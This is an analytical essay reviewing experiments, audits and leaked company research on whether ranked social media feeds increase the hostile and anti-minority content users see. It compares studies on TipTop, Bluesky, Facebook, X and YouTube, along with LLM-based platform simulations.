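Muslims who scrolled past hateful posts may have ended up among the light viewers, and their personalised feed would then have shielded them from such posts. Those who followed political news closely, or stopped to look at attacks on their community, may have ended up among the heavy viewers without ever wanting to see toxic posts. A random feed would then have spared them many of those posts.

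Researchers might be able to find this out from records TipTop already has. Both Hindu and Muslim devotional posts are popular there, so researchers could compare people who mostly viewed Muslim devotional posts before the experiment with people who mostly viewed Hindu ones. This would be a rough substitute for asking users their religion, and it would raise privacy concerns in a country where users might have good reason not to want a list of their likely religions to exist.

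### Sharing toxic posts

With the random feed, people shared 20% fewer toxic posts but were more likely to share the ones they saw. Averaged across people, the ratio of toxic posts shared to toxic posts viewed rose by 18%, from about 4.0% to 4.7%. Dividing all toxic shares by all toxic views gives a smaller rise of about 10%. The figures differ because the average gives someone who saw two toxic posts the same weight as someone who saw 50.

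Kalra interprets the rise as people seeking out what they like when the feed stops supplying it. People did search more, but searches led to only 0.01% of the posts they viewed, far too few to explain the result. A simpler possibility is that some people like to send their friends a toxic post every so often. If someone usually shares one of every 25 toxic posts they see, and the feed then shows them only 20, they may still share one, which would raise their rate from 4% to 5% without any extra effort.

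Kalra also estimates how much the feed influences what people share, using the formula

s = q^θ × p^(1−θ)

Here s is the toxic fraction of what someone shares, q is the toxic fraction of their feed, p is their own taste for toxic posts, and θ is the influence of the feed, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). She puts θ at 0.16. If p and q were both 10% and the platform then halved the toxic fraction of the feed, the toxic fraction of what the person shares would fall only from 10% to about 9%.

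The estimate depends on the assumption that people's feeds matched their tastes exactly before the experiment. If TipTop's ranking had treated shock as interest, as the theory of engagement ranking suggests it could, the formula would count some of the platform's mistakes as users' tastes. One month may also be too short for habits to change. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the groups after the experiment, but its published questions cover subjects such as wealth taxes and affirmative action, not hatred of Muslims.

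Platforms can also mix personalised and random posts in one feed. Kalra used her model to simulate such feeds for people with a strong taste for toxic posts. When 60% of the feed was random, they shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they saw fewer. At 80% or more, they shared fewer largely because they used the platform less. TipTop would not test a version aimed only at these users because it wanted to remain politically neutral.

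### Three feeds on Bluesky

The Indian experiment compared a company's own ranking with a scrambled version of it. On Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, researchers could write every ranking themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026, by a team under the psychologist William Brady. The team recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly gave each of them one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election:

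- **Engagement:** a feed built to imitate those of X and Meta.
- **Chronological:** the baseline for comparison.
- **"Diversified extremity":** a feed that reduced the influence of extreme users, partly by ranking people who post constantly lower.

The team analysed about 20 million posts. Around 6% of posts on the network were toxic and nearly a quarter were political, according to *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026), an article from Northwestern's business school.

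Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed amplified toxic political posts, moral outrage and political content. Northwestern puts the increase in outrage and political content at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight puts the post-election increase in political posts alone at 57.3%, so the increase in outrage was probably larger. Neither account gives a percentage for toxic posts.

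Because the team wrote the engagement ranking and didn't have to guess at a company's secret formula, this is good causal evidence that favouring reactions can itself amplify abusive political content. But the team's formula may be cruder than the ones platforms use. X, for example, subtracts points for predicted blocks and reports, and it is unclear from either account of the experiment whether the Bluesky version did anything similar.

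The experiment also provides some evidence that a few enthusiasts can change everyone's feed, as in the model by Germano and colleagues. Hardly any participants engaged with toxic posts, and those with the engagement feed didn't post, like or share differently from the others. But a small group of very active people on Bluesky wrote and reacted to extreme posts, and the ranking then showed those posts to people who had shown no interest in them. If the same happens with racist posts, users could see them without having done anything to encourage them.

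The diversified feed reduced toxic posts and outrage compared with the engagement feed. After the election, people who had the diversified feed also enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did. By contrast, people disliked TipTop's random feed. A platform may be able to show people fewer abusive posts and keep them happy by changing how it selects posts, without giving up selection altogether.

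It isn't clear how the diversified feed achieved this. According to Northwestern University, the feed was designed partly to make toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight instead quotes Brady as saying that the team made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evened out users' influence. If the ranking penalised toxic posts directly, the design itself would have lowered toxicity. If it didn't, the result is more interesting, because a platform could reduce abuse without recognising it, including coded insults that a classifier misses, provided that they came from the same few people.

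The researchers note that Bluesky's users lean left. Open attacks on minorities may therefore be rarer there than on X. The hostility the experiment measured was largely between Democrats and Republicans. People with the engagement feed came to overestimate how much their network disliked the other party. The researchers do not report asking them how they thought their network felt about migrants or Muslims.

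### Re-ranking Facebook, Reddit and X

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outsiders could improve the feeds of established platforms. A browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 posts that Facebook, Reddit or X was about to show and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder them, delete some or add others. The 9,386 participants were Americans who used these sites on a computer. Each saw either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives, starting as early as September 2024 and ending in February 2025.

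| Ranking | What it did | Effect on partisan polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up compassionate, curious and well-reasoned posts | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that showed a party or its supporters acting against type | Not significant |
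| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 standard deviations |

Polarisation here means the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one, including whether they would be comfortable having friends on the other side. Across all five rankings, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compare this with a long-term rise of about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the rankings reversed about two and a half years of that rise. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, their article on the results, acknowledges that the change is small.

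The gap narrowed partly because people felt warmer towards the other side and partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The new rankings had no significant effect on empathy for the other side or on support for partisan violence.

The effects on use were also small. On average, people spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X is surprising if X's ranking was already the best available for keeping people there. By contrast, when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, people spent less time on the platforms. One difference is that hiding posts leaves people with less to read, while these rankings promoted or added other posts.

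People also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The ranking that moved toxic posts down did not have this effect. It is the most relevant of the five rankings to minorities because it penalised "identity attack", among other features. But Stray and colleagues judged it by how partisans felt about each other, and their main paper doesn't report whether Black or Muslim participants saw fewer attacks on their own groups.

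The team may have the data to find out whether non-white users encounter more identity attacks than white users do. It recorded 196 million items from participants' feeds, and about 35% of participants, or roughly 3,300 people, were not white. The Twitter recordings from 2023 are far smaller and contain too few racist tweets for a useful comparison. The team could compare white and non-white users among the 2,729 people who kept the normal feeds, then use the data from people with the altered ranking to estimate how much of that exposure a platform could remove. Neither analysis would cover phone use.

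On her *Research* page, Kalra describes an experiment in India that looked more directly at minorities. A large platform showed people more politically neutral local news, and their interactions with polarising content fell by 3%. The study focused on anti-minority posts, but it measured how people interacted with them, not how many they saw. The effect is modest, though the change was also much milder than scrambling the whole feed.

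### Moving partisan attacks up or down

Stray's team built on a method that Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues had used on X in July and August 2024. Piccardi's team used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hatred or anti-democratic attitudes, and their browser extension moved those posts down in some people's feeds and up in others'. The resulting paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), appeared in *Science* in 2025.

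After about ten days, people who saw less of this material felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees cooler, according to Tech Policy Press' *Algorithms shift polarization why does policy still miss the real problem*. During the experiment, Donald Trump survived an assassination attempt and Joe Biden left the presidential race, which may have made people's feelings unusually easy to change.

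This experiment shows that the position of hostile posts in a feed can affect how readers feel about the people those posts target. It doesn't show that X had been ranking the posts too high, because the researchers chose where to move them. A similar experiment could move posts attacking migrants up or down and then ask readers how they feel about migrants. To study the effect on members of the targeted group, researchers would need to measure something else, such as whether they feel safe.

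### Switching to a chronological feed

Several experiments have used only the options platforms already offer. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users to stay on either X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration, crime and inflation. People who switched the other way did not change their views.

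Neither switch affected how people felt about the two parties, and the main paper does not report how toxic the feeds were. The measure of priorities combines immigration with other subjects, so the shift doesn't mean that participants became more hostile to migrants.

The experiment is more useful as evidence about the chronological baseline. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds, which they were not using, then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Earlier ranking can therefore affect what a chronological feed shows. If someone follows a provocative account because the ranked feed recommended it, that account's posts will appear in both feeds, and comparing the two will miss some of the effect of ranking.

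During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts from other users' feeds, and showed a third group fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. People with the chronological feed used the platforms less, but Stray and colleagues describe the effects of all these changes on political attitudes as null. This may partly be because most participants had already spent years building lists of friends and pages with help from Facebook's recommendations.

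In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues found that a chronological feed on Facebook contained less uncivil content and fewer posts with slurs than the ranked feed, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The finding on slurs is more relevant to minorities' complaints than most American findings are, because many slurs refer to race, religion or sexuality. But the experiment is six years old, and Meta has since changed both its ranking and its moderation.

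### Choosing a comparison

These experiments can appear to contradict each other because they compare ranked feeds with different things.

| Experiment | Comparison | Question it can answer | Whose treatment it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra, TipTop | Feed built around average tastes | What does personalisation change? | Anyone, with a rough measure for Muslims |
| Brady's team, Bluesky | Chronological feed | What does favouring engagement add? | Mainly political opponents |
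| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | The platform's normal ranking | Can a different ranking do better? | Political opponents |
| Piccardi's team, X | The same feed with hostile posts moved | How do such posts affect readers? | Political opponents |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | X's other tab | What happens when a user switches? | No measure of abuse in the main results |
| Meta, 2020 | Chronological feed | What happens when ranking stops? | Anyone, for slurs and incivility |

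As an invented example, suppose 3 in every 100 posts in a Muslim user's personalised feed are anti-Muslim. A feed built around average tastes would contain 5, because many other people like such posts, while a chronological feed from the accounts she follows would contain 1. Her personalised feed therefore shows her 40% fewer anti-Muslim posts than the average-taste feed, but three times as many as the chronological one. A company and its critics could each truthfully cite the comparison that suited them.

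Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one would help a Muslim user choose between the two tabs. An engineer deciding whether to personalise recommendations of strangers' posts would need the comparison with the average feed. Neither comparison would show how few anti-Muslim posts a ranking could show the user if its designers tried to keep them out of her feed. To find out, the platform would have to build such a ranking and test it against the current one, with Muslim users judging the posts.

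## User choice and platform design as rival explanations

In Kalra's Indian experiment, personalisation showed the most toxic posts to people who had already been seeing a lot of them. A defender of ranking could reply that people who see extreme content mostly go looking for it, that the ranking software only learns what they like, and that they would find much the same material without it.

The best evidence for this view comes from YouTube, where researchers have compared what people watched with what the site recommended.

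### Who watches extremist channels

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded the browsing of 1,181 American adults between July and December 2020 for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*. Their browser extension also captured the recommendations YouTube showed beside each video, so they knew both what it offered and what people chose. They used lists compiled by scholars and campaign groups to identify 290 extremist channels, many of them white supremacist.

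Only 6% of participants watched anything from extremist channels, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on them. Many participants had answered questions about women and Black people in a 2018 survey. The study's model predicts about five seconds of extremist videos a week for a person with the lowest possible score for hostile sexism, and 51 minutes for a person with the highest. The videos people watched in 2020 can't have caused attitudes they already held in 2018, although earlier videos might have.

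People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views. About 47% of visits to extremist videos came from outside YouTube, for example through a link on another social network, which is not much higher than the 41% for ordinary videos.

The team also looked for "rabbit holes", in which YouTube leads people to more extreme material than they had chosen. They counted cases where a participant followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. Only 3% of participants did this at least once, and 1% reached an extremist channel that way. Chen and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds. If the sample is representative, even 3% is about 8 million American adults.

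### Letting the recommender choose

Viewing records can't show what a person would have watched if they had chosen differently. To find out, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, copied the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of whom watched a lot of far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order. One account then continued with the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The other three followed fixed rules:

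- **Up next:** always play the top recommendation beside the current video.
- **Random sidebar:** play any of the top 30 recommendations beside it.
- **Random homepage:** play any of the top 15 videos on the homepage.

The researchers gave each video a partisan score based on its channel, with positive scores for the right and negative ones for the left. They then calculated

preference = score on the person's own path − score on the recommended path

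Under all three rules, right-wing viewers chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have supplied, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. A separate experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. The recommender seems to have pulled committed partisans back towards the centre.

In another experiment, accounts played 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos. A small share remained on the homepage even after 90, and the homepage changed more slowly for accounts that had begun with 120 far-right videos. Users can therefore get rid of most far-right recommendations by changing what they watch.

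These findings describe YouTube on desktop computers in early 2023. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to show less borderline material, so the results may not apply to the site before then. The findings also concern partisanship, and a partisan video may not attack any minority. For centrist viewers, the recommended and chosen paths had similar average scores, but these averages can hide extremes because one far-left video and one far-right video can average out to zero.

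### Newer work on YouTube

Two papers from 2026 complicate the argument, although both use data from 2021 and 2022 and so don't test the current site.

In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) ran more than 12,000 automated sessions on the French version of YouTube's "News" section before the 2022 presidential election. Each session started with no viewing history and a randomly chosen news video. Autoplay chose the next four videos, and the software recorded what YouTube recommended alongside them. Far-left and far-right figures were disproportionately prominent among politicians.

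A new account has no history, so its own past choices can't explain what YouTube shows it, but other people's choices might. YouTube may fall back on what is popular when it has no data on a visitor, and the politicians at the extremes may have published more videos or more popular ones. If so, other users' preferences determine what a newcomer sees, which is different from each user getting what they chose.

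Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, asked whether channels lead their audiences or follow them. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in 2021 and again a year later, and identified those who had become much more willing to support lawbreaking or violence on behalf of their views. They had enough viewing data to compare 52 of these people with 286 whose views had stayed about the same. The channels that particularly appealed to the first group used about 40% more angry language.

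Over time, changes in what channels produced mostly came before changes in what people watched. For anger among the group that became more extreme, the influence seemed to run in both directions. This doesn't fit well with a pure demand account, in which audience changes would always come first. However, the timing is only suggestive, because a news event could affect producers first and viewers a little later. The measures also relied largely on word counts and did not identify attacks on minorities.

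### Why this doesn't explain what targets see

The YouTube research explains a good deal about who consumes extremist videos. It explains much less about the complaint against feeds, which comes from people who don't want such material.

YouTube's viewing figures count clicks. When YouTube recommends an extremist video, the user sees a title and thumbnail and can ignore them. TikTok, Instagram's Reels and X show the post itself, so a person can see a racist joke without having chosen anything except to keep scrolling.

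In the 2020 records, people who subscribed to no extremist channels accounted for only 15% of views of those channels but received 55% of the recommendations to them. There were far more of these people than subscribers, so each of them rarely saw such a recommendation. A study of a scrolling feed would still count each recommendation as exposure.

Clicks on hostile content can also come from the people it attacks. A Jewish woman who opens a neo-Nazi video to find out whether it names her synagogue appears in the data as a viewer of neo-Nazi videos. Viewers like her can't account for much of the viewing that Chen and colleagues recorded, because a few resentful people did most of it. But her feed depends on her own record, and clicks she made out of alarm could be most of the evidence the software has about her. Replies written in self-defence have the same effect when a platform counts them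 as interest.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) compared what American social media users aged 18 to 24 engaged with and what they said they wanted to see. Participants spent a minute with a mock feed of eight posts, reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts to show what they would like in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap if someone had engaged with low-quality news but gave that type of content no more than one coin. Of the 38 people who otherwise qualified, 34 showed a gap.

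The researchers interviewed 20 people. One recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then seeing many similar ones. Several blamed the platforms for favouring popular or provocative content over what users value.

A sceptic would say that the coins measure how people like to see themselves, and that people asked about an ideal feed overstate their preference for fact-checkers over gossip. Kim's team tried to reduce this problem by having interviewees design a feed for a fictional person. That removes the temptation to flatter oneself, but interviewees may then choose what they think others ought to see, which could be even further from what anyone enjoys.

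The objection is weaker when posts attack the user's own group. People look serious when they claim to prefer reliable news, but a gay man gains little by pretending to dislike homophobic insults. He may still want to know what people are saying, as many of YouGov's participants did.

### What design does without ranking

According to the design argument, hostility would spread on social media even if feeds weren't ranked. Suppose a Sikh councillor posts about a festival on a platform with only chronological feeds, which don't rely on software to predict users' reactions. Strangers can reply with abuse that anyone who opens the post may see. Someone with 50,000 followers can quote the post and add an insult. One of the councillor's friends may then repost the insult to condemn it, which exposes it to people who would never follow its author.

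Anonymity probably makes the first two steps easier by reducing the risk to the abuser's job or reputation. But it can't be essential, since verified accounts posted over half of the content in the antisemitic feed that the Nexus Project described.

The argument is hard to test on a real platform, because researchers can't rebuild Facebook without reposts. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small artificial platform instead. Its 500 users were characters based on real respondents to an American election survey, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, decided what each one did. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Users could not reply, quote posts or send private messages.

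Three patterns emerged. The users sorted themselves by party, which the researchers measured with the E–I index:

E–I index = (links between parties − links within parties) ÷ all links

The average score was −0.84, which means about 92% of the links were within a party. Attention was very unequal, with a tenth of the posts getting 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

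Larooij and Törnberg blame a loop between reposting and following. People repost what provokes them, and some of their followers discover and follow the original author, whose next post then has a larger audience. The researchers say their platform had no recommendation algorithm, but half of each user's timeline consisted of widely reposted posts by strangers. That is a simple form of engagement ranking, so the basic version of the platform can't show what happens without such ranking.

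They also ran a version that showed strangers' posts newest first, which tests the design argument much better. Attention was spread more evenly, and the most popular user's following fell from about 203 to 56, but users still sorted themselves by party. The link between partisanship and influence grew stronger, perhaps because extreme posts stood out more in an otherwise bland feed. If real platforms behave this way, a chronological feed would stop a few accounts from dominating but wouldn't remove extreme users' advantage.

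The simulation doesn't measure hostility to minorities, and its characters couldn't do many things abusers do, such as insult someone in the replies.

### How far to trust simulated users

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about social media, including claims that it creates echo chambers. A simulated Republican may follow other Republicans because real ones do, or because the model has learned to reproduce those claims. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) warn about this problem in a separate review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, and note that models tend to portray social groups as exaggerated stereotypes. They also find that many studies judge their simulations mainly by whether the behaviour seems believable.

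Small changes to a simulation can have large effects. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a game in which simulated players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Rewriting the same character description as a list instead of a paragraph cut cooperation by 76 percentage points with one model and by about one point with another.

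The team also simulated 100 users arguing about AI regulation. When users began with slightly more links to people who agreed with them, interactions within each camp rose from 46% of the total to 54%. Ye and colleagues don't consider this a fault, because real networks differ in the same way. But whether a simulation produces an echo chamber can therefore depend on how the researchers set up the starting network.

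Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other language models and found the same broad patterns. The patterns are therefore less likely to come from a quirk of one model, though all three could reproduce the same stereotypes.

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, are more optimistic. They showed real tweets to 13,835 simulated users and found that adding news to a feed increased engagement with news, as it had in an experiment with people. Putting two news posts near the top of a 40-post feed had a far larger effect, raising news from 1% to 41% of everything the simulated users reacted to. They did not compare that result with human behaviour, and it seems too large to be realistic. They recommend using such simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, not to replace those tests.

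The artificial platform is therefore best read as showing that harmful patterns could arise without engagement ranking. It doesn't show how much of the hostility on real platforms arises that way. For minority users, reports of where people see abuse are probably safer evidence. Respondents to the Goldsmiths survey most often reported seeing it in comments, which would exist with or without a ranked feed.

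### When there are more hostile posts to show

A feed can also get worse because people are posting more hate or because moderators are removing less of it. A simple formula separates this from amplification:

hostile posts seen = posts viewed × hostile share of the available posts × *a*

Here *a* is how many times as common hostile posts are in the feed as among the posts available to it. Suppose a user views 300 posts a day, one in 1,000 of the available posts is hostile, and *a* is 1.5. She sees about three hostile posts a week. If the hostile share of available posts doubles to two in 1,000, she sees about six. She could reasonably conclude that the algorithm has begun to promote hostile posts more, although *a* has not changed.

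Generative AI makes such an increase more likely, because one person can now produce realistic images and videos quickly and cheaply. CyberWell (2026), which monitors antisemitism online, collected 307 antisemitic posts made with AI between January 2025 and February 2026. The posts had over 30 million views in total, and 98% of them dated from June 2025 or later. CyberWell interprets this as a sharp rise. The pattern may partly reflect when the group began looking hard for AI content, but better video tools would also produce it.

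The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025) found a similar rise in India after January 2024 in a collection of 1,326 AI-generated anti-Muslim images and videos. Its researchers chose 297 accounts they already knew to be hateful, so the collection can't show what share of all posts was hateful.

One case shows how such a post can stay online. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a fake video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appears to say that refugees are welcome even if they rape women, because white people do that too. The councillor and another person reported the video, but Meta's systems did not send it to a human reviewer, even after both appealed.

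One of the two then took the case to the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions. Meta told the Board that the video broke no rules and didn't need a label saying it was AI-generated. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, published in September 2026, the Board overruled Meta and ordered the video's removal. The majority decided that the video accused refugees as a group of sexual violence. A minority saw it as political speech about the councillor's supposed opinions.

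The video and its album had just over 5,000 views, so Facebook's ranking can't have promoted it much. The failure was in moderation. Any feed that included the account could have shown the video, whatever order it put posts in. Meta's looser rules since January 2025 may have made such cases more common, which would raise exposure under every kind of ranking.

The supply of hostile content depends partly on ranking, because people make more of what gets seen. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed a man who made a living from AI-generated anti-Muslim content on Facebook. His accounts called for the deportation of all Muslims from the UK, and many of his videos had hundreds of thousands of views. Meta removed the accounts after the journalists contacted it. If most of those views came from a ranked feed, ranking helped fund the production of more videos.

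### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different results when a user changes one thing. For example, a Muslim woman might use X's ranked feed, follow several news accounts and often reply to posts attacking Muslims. The table shows what she should expect from each change if one explanation accounted for most of the hostile posts she sees.

| Main cause | She switches to a chronological feed | She stays on the ranked feed but stops replying | She unfollows news accounts |
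|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking | Hostile posts become rarer, even among posts from accounts she follows | They become rarer as the system learns | Little change in posts from strangers |
| Her own choices | Little lasting change, because she looks for them elsewhere | They become rarer if her replies expressed interest | They become rarer, unless she finds the same news elsewhere |
| Platform design | Abusive comments, quotes and reposts continue | Fewer people abuse her directly, but her feed changes little | She sees fewer abusive comment threads |
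| Supply and moderation | Both feeds still get worse after events such as a terrorist attack | No change | Only the hostile posts that came through those accounts disappear |

The result of switching away from an engagement-ranked feed is the easiest to misread, because the switch also removes recommended posts from strangers. Suppose a user had been seeing 20 hostile items a week: ten posts from strangers, four posts from accounts she follows and six comments. After the switch, she sees no posts from strangers, three from accounts she follows and the same six comments. The total has fallen by more than half, to nine, but only the drop from four to three clearly reflects the order of the posts. The ten posts from strangers could have appeared because of engagement ranking or just because the feed included strangers. The six comments, which the switch did not affect, point to platform design.

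If a user stops replying to hostile posts and then sees fewer of them, she will know that her replies were attracting them. She still won't know whether the feed had correctly detected an interest or mistaken her anger for one, since either would produce the same drop. The user-choice explanation fits her if she misses the arguments and goes looking for them, but if she is relieved, the feed was wrong about her interest.

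Unfollowing news accounts is the least informative of the three changes because it has several effects at once. It removes posts she chose to receive, the comments under them and some of the supply, and the ranking system may treat it as a sign that she has lost interest in the subject. She could learn more by still following the accounts but not opening the comments for two weeks. If most of the abuse disappears, it was coming from the comments rather than the posts in her feed.

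## What companies' own research and required audits show

The company that runs a feed can study why hostile posts reach users by switching off one ranking signal for a million randomly chosen people and counting the hostile posts they see. It can learn much more this way than a user can by changing one habit at a time.

Companies rarely publish the results of such tests, so most of what outsiders know comes from lawsuits, summaries that companies chose to release, and leaks. The largest leak came in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal documents. Leaked slides often give a figure without explaining the method. Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, complained that staff had written the slides for colleagues who "understood the limitations of the research". Raychoudhury was Facebook's head of research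 and was defending studies of teenagers, but the point applies to the ranking memos too. Leaks are also selective, since a test that found no problem is unlikely to make the news.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using it. In January 2018 it announced that the feed would favour posts that got people interacting with friends and family. Germano and colleagues used this change to test their model. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe the internal points system Facebook used to measure the change's success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30.

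Later that year the head of BuzzFeed told Facebook that the publisher's most divisive material was going viral. His example was a list of things that almost all white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If Facebook had counted every comment as significant, the comments alone would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes. The list didn't attack a minority, but a formula that rewards arguments about race could also reward posts that do.

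BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience, so it had a reason to complain about any change that hurt it. But Facebook's own researchers were also worried, because they found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new ranking favoured. A Polish political party told them that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. If that is right, the ranking affected what people wrote as well as which posts it selected.

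The change also had benefits. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. He was answering a broader charge than the researchers' claim about what the feed was spreading.

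Part of Facebook's formula raised a post if the software expected people to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Staff later found that reducing this part for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it if it reduced engagement much, according to a memo by the manager who briefed him. The reported tests measured false content, not attacks on minorities.

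### The angry reaction

Facebook came closest to isolating a single signal when it reduced the value of its "angry" emoji. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace the weights through the leaked documents:

| Period | Like | Love | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After a cut in 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| After a cut in 2020 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

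Under Facebook's 2017 ranking weights, ten angry reactions counted for more than 40 likes. Zuckerberg had encouraged users to press "angry" on things they disliked, but this made Facebook show them more of the same. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on toxic political posts and misinformation. Staff proposed reducing the weight of angry reactions that year, but Facebook decided against treating emotional reactions differently from one another.

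Reason (2021) objects that press coverage left out the "love" reaction, which had the same weight as "angry". People clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so "love" had about 25 times as much influence overall. This fairly corrects the idea that Facebook's formula relied mainly on anger. But ranking compares posts with one another, so a reaction that is rare overall can still determine the position of the few posts that attract a lot of it.

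After the weight went to zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. People used Facebook as much as before. A company may therefore be able to remove a harmful signal without losing users' attention, although the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggests that it would lose some by hiding all toxic posts.

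This is some of the best evidence from inside a company that a ranking signal was spreading harmful material. But it doesn't isolate that signal's effect, because Facebook raised the weights of "love" and "sad" and stopped counting one-character comments at the same time. The reported results also include no mention of hate speech or of which groups the posts attacked.

The documents also show that a post could spread widely even after Facebook had judged it harmful and tried to demote it. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software judged harmful. The average score was a few hundred, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as much as a billion. Half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of a feed.

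### Turning the ranking off

One internal test points the other way. In February 2018, a Facebook researcher turned off almost all ranking for 0.05% of users, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), which draws on a report by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Engagement fell, and posts from Facebook groups rose to the top. People also hid 50% more posts, according to the same report, quoted in Birchtree's *Facebook Switched to a Reverse-Chronological Timeline, Facebook Made More Money*.

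Hiding a post explicitly signals that someone doesn't want it, so the 50% increase in hiding suggests that ranking had been keeping out a lot of unwanted material. Part of the increase may reflect more scrolling. Facebook earned more from advertisements during the test, which suggests that people saw more posts. If they saw 20% more, for example, the rate of hiding per post would have risen by only 25% (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25).

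The published accounts don't give people's reasons for hiding posts. A lot of dull posts from a gardening group could raise the figure as much as a lot of racist ones. The test is therefore evidence against the claim that ranking makes feeds worse in general, but it can't show whether ranking adds hostile posts. Facebook could have found out by having raters judge a sample of the hidden posts.

### A test account in India

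In February 2019 a Facebook employee created an account to see what the platform would show a new user in India. The account followed only the pages and groups that Facebook recommended. *Facebook has struggled to curb divisive content in India* (Saaliq and Pathi, 2021) reports that over three weeks the account's feed filled with what the employee called a "near constant barrage of polarizing nationalist content, misinformation, and violence and gore". The recommended groups were full of anti-Pakistan and Islamophobic posts, including a picture of a man holding a severed head.

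News reports differ on where the imaginary user lived. The New York Times' *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech* places the account in Kerala, in the south, while Malay Mail (2021), citing The Washington Post, describes a 21-year-old woman in northern India. Both describe a three-week period and a large volume of hateful or inflammatory posts.

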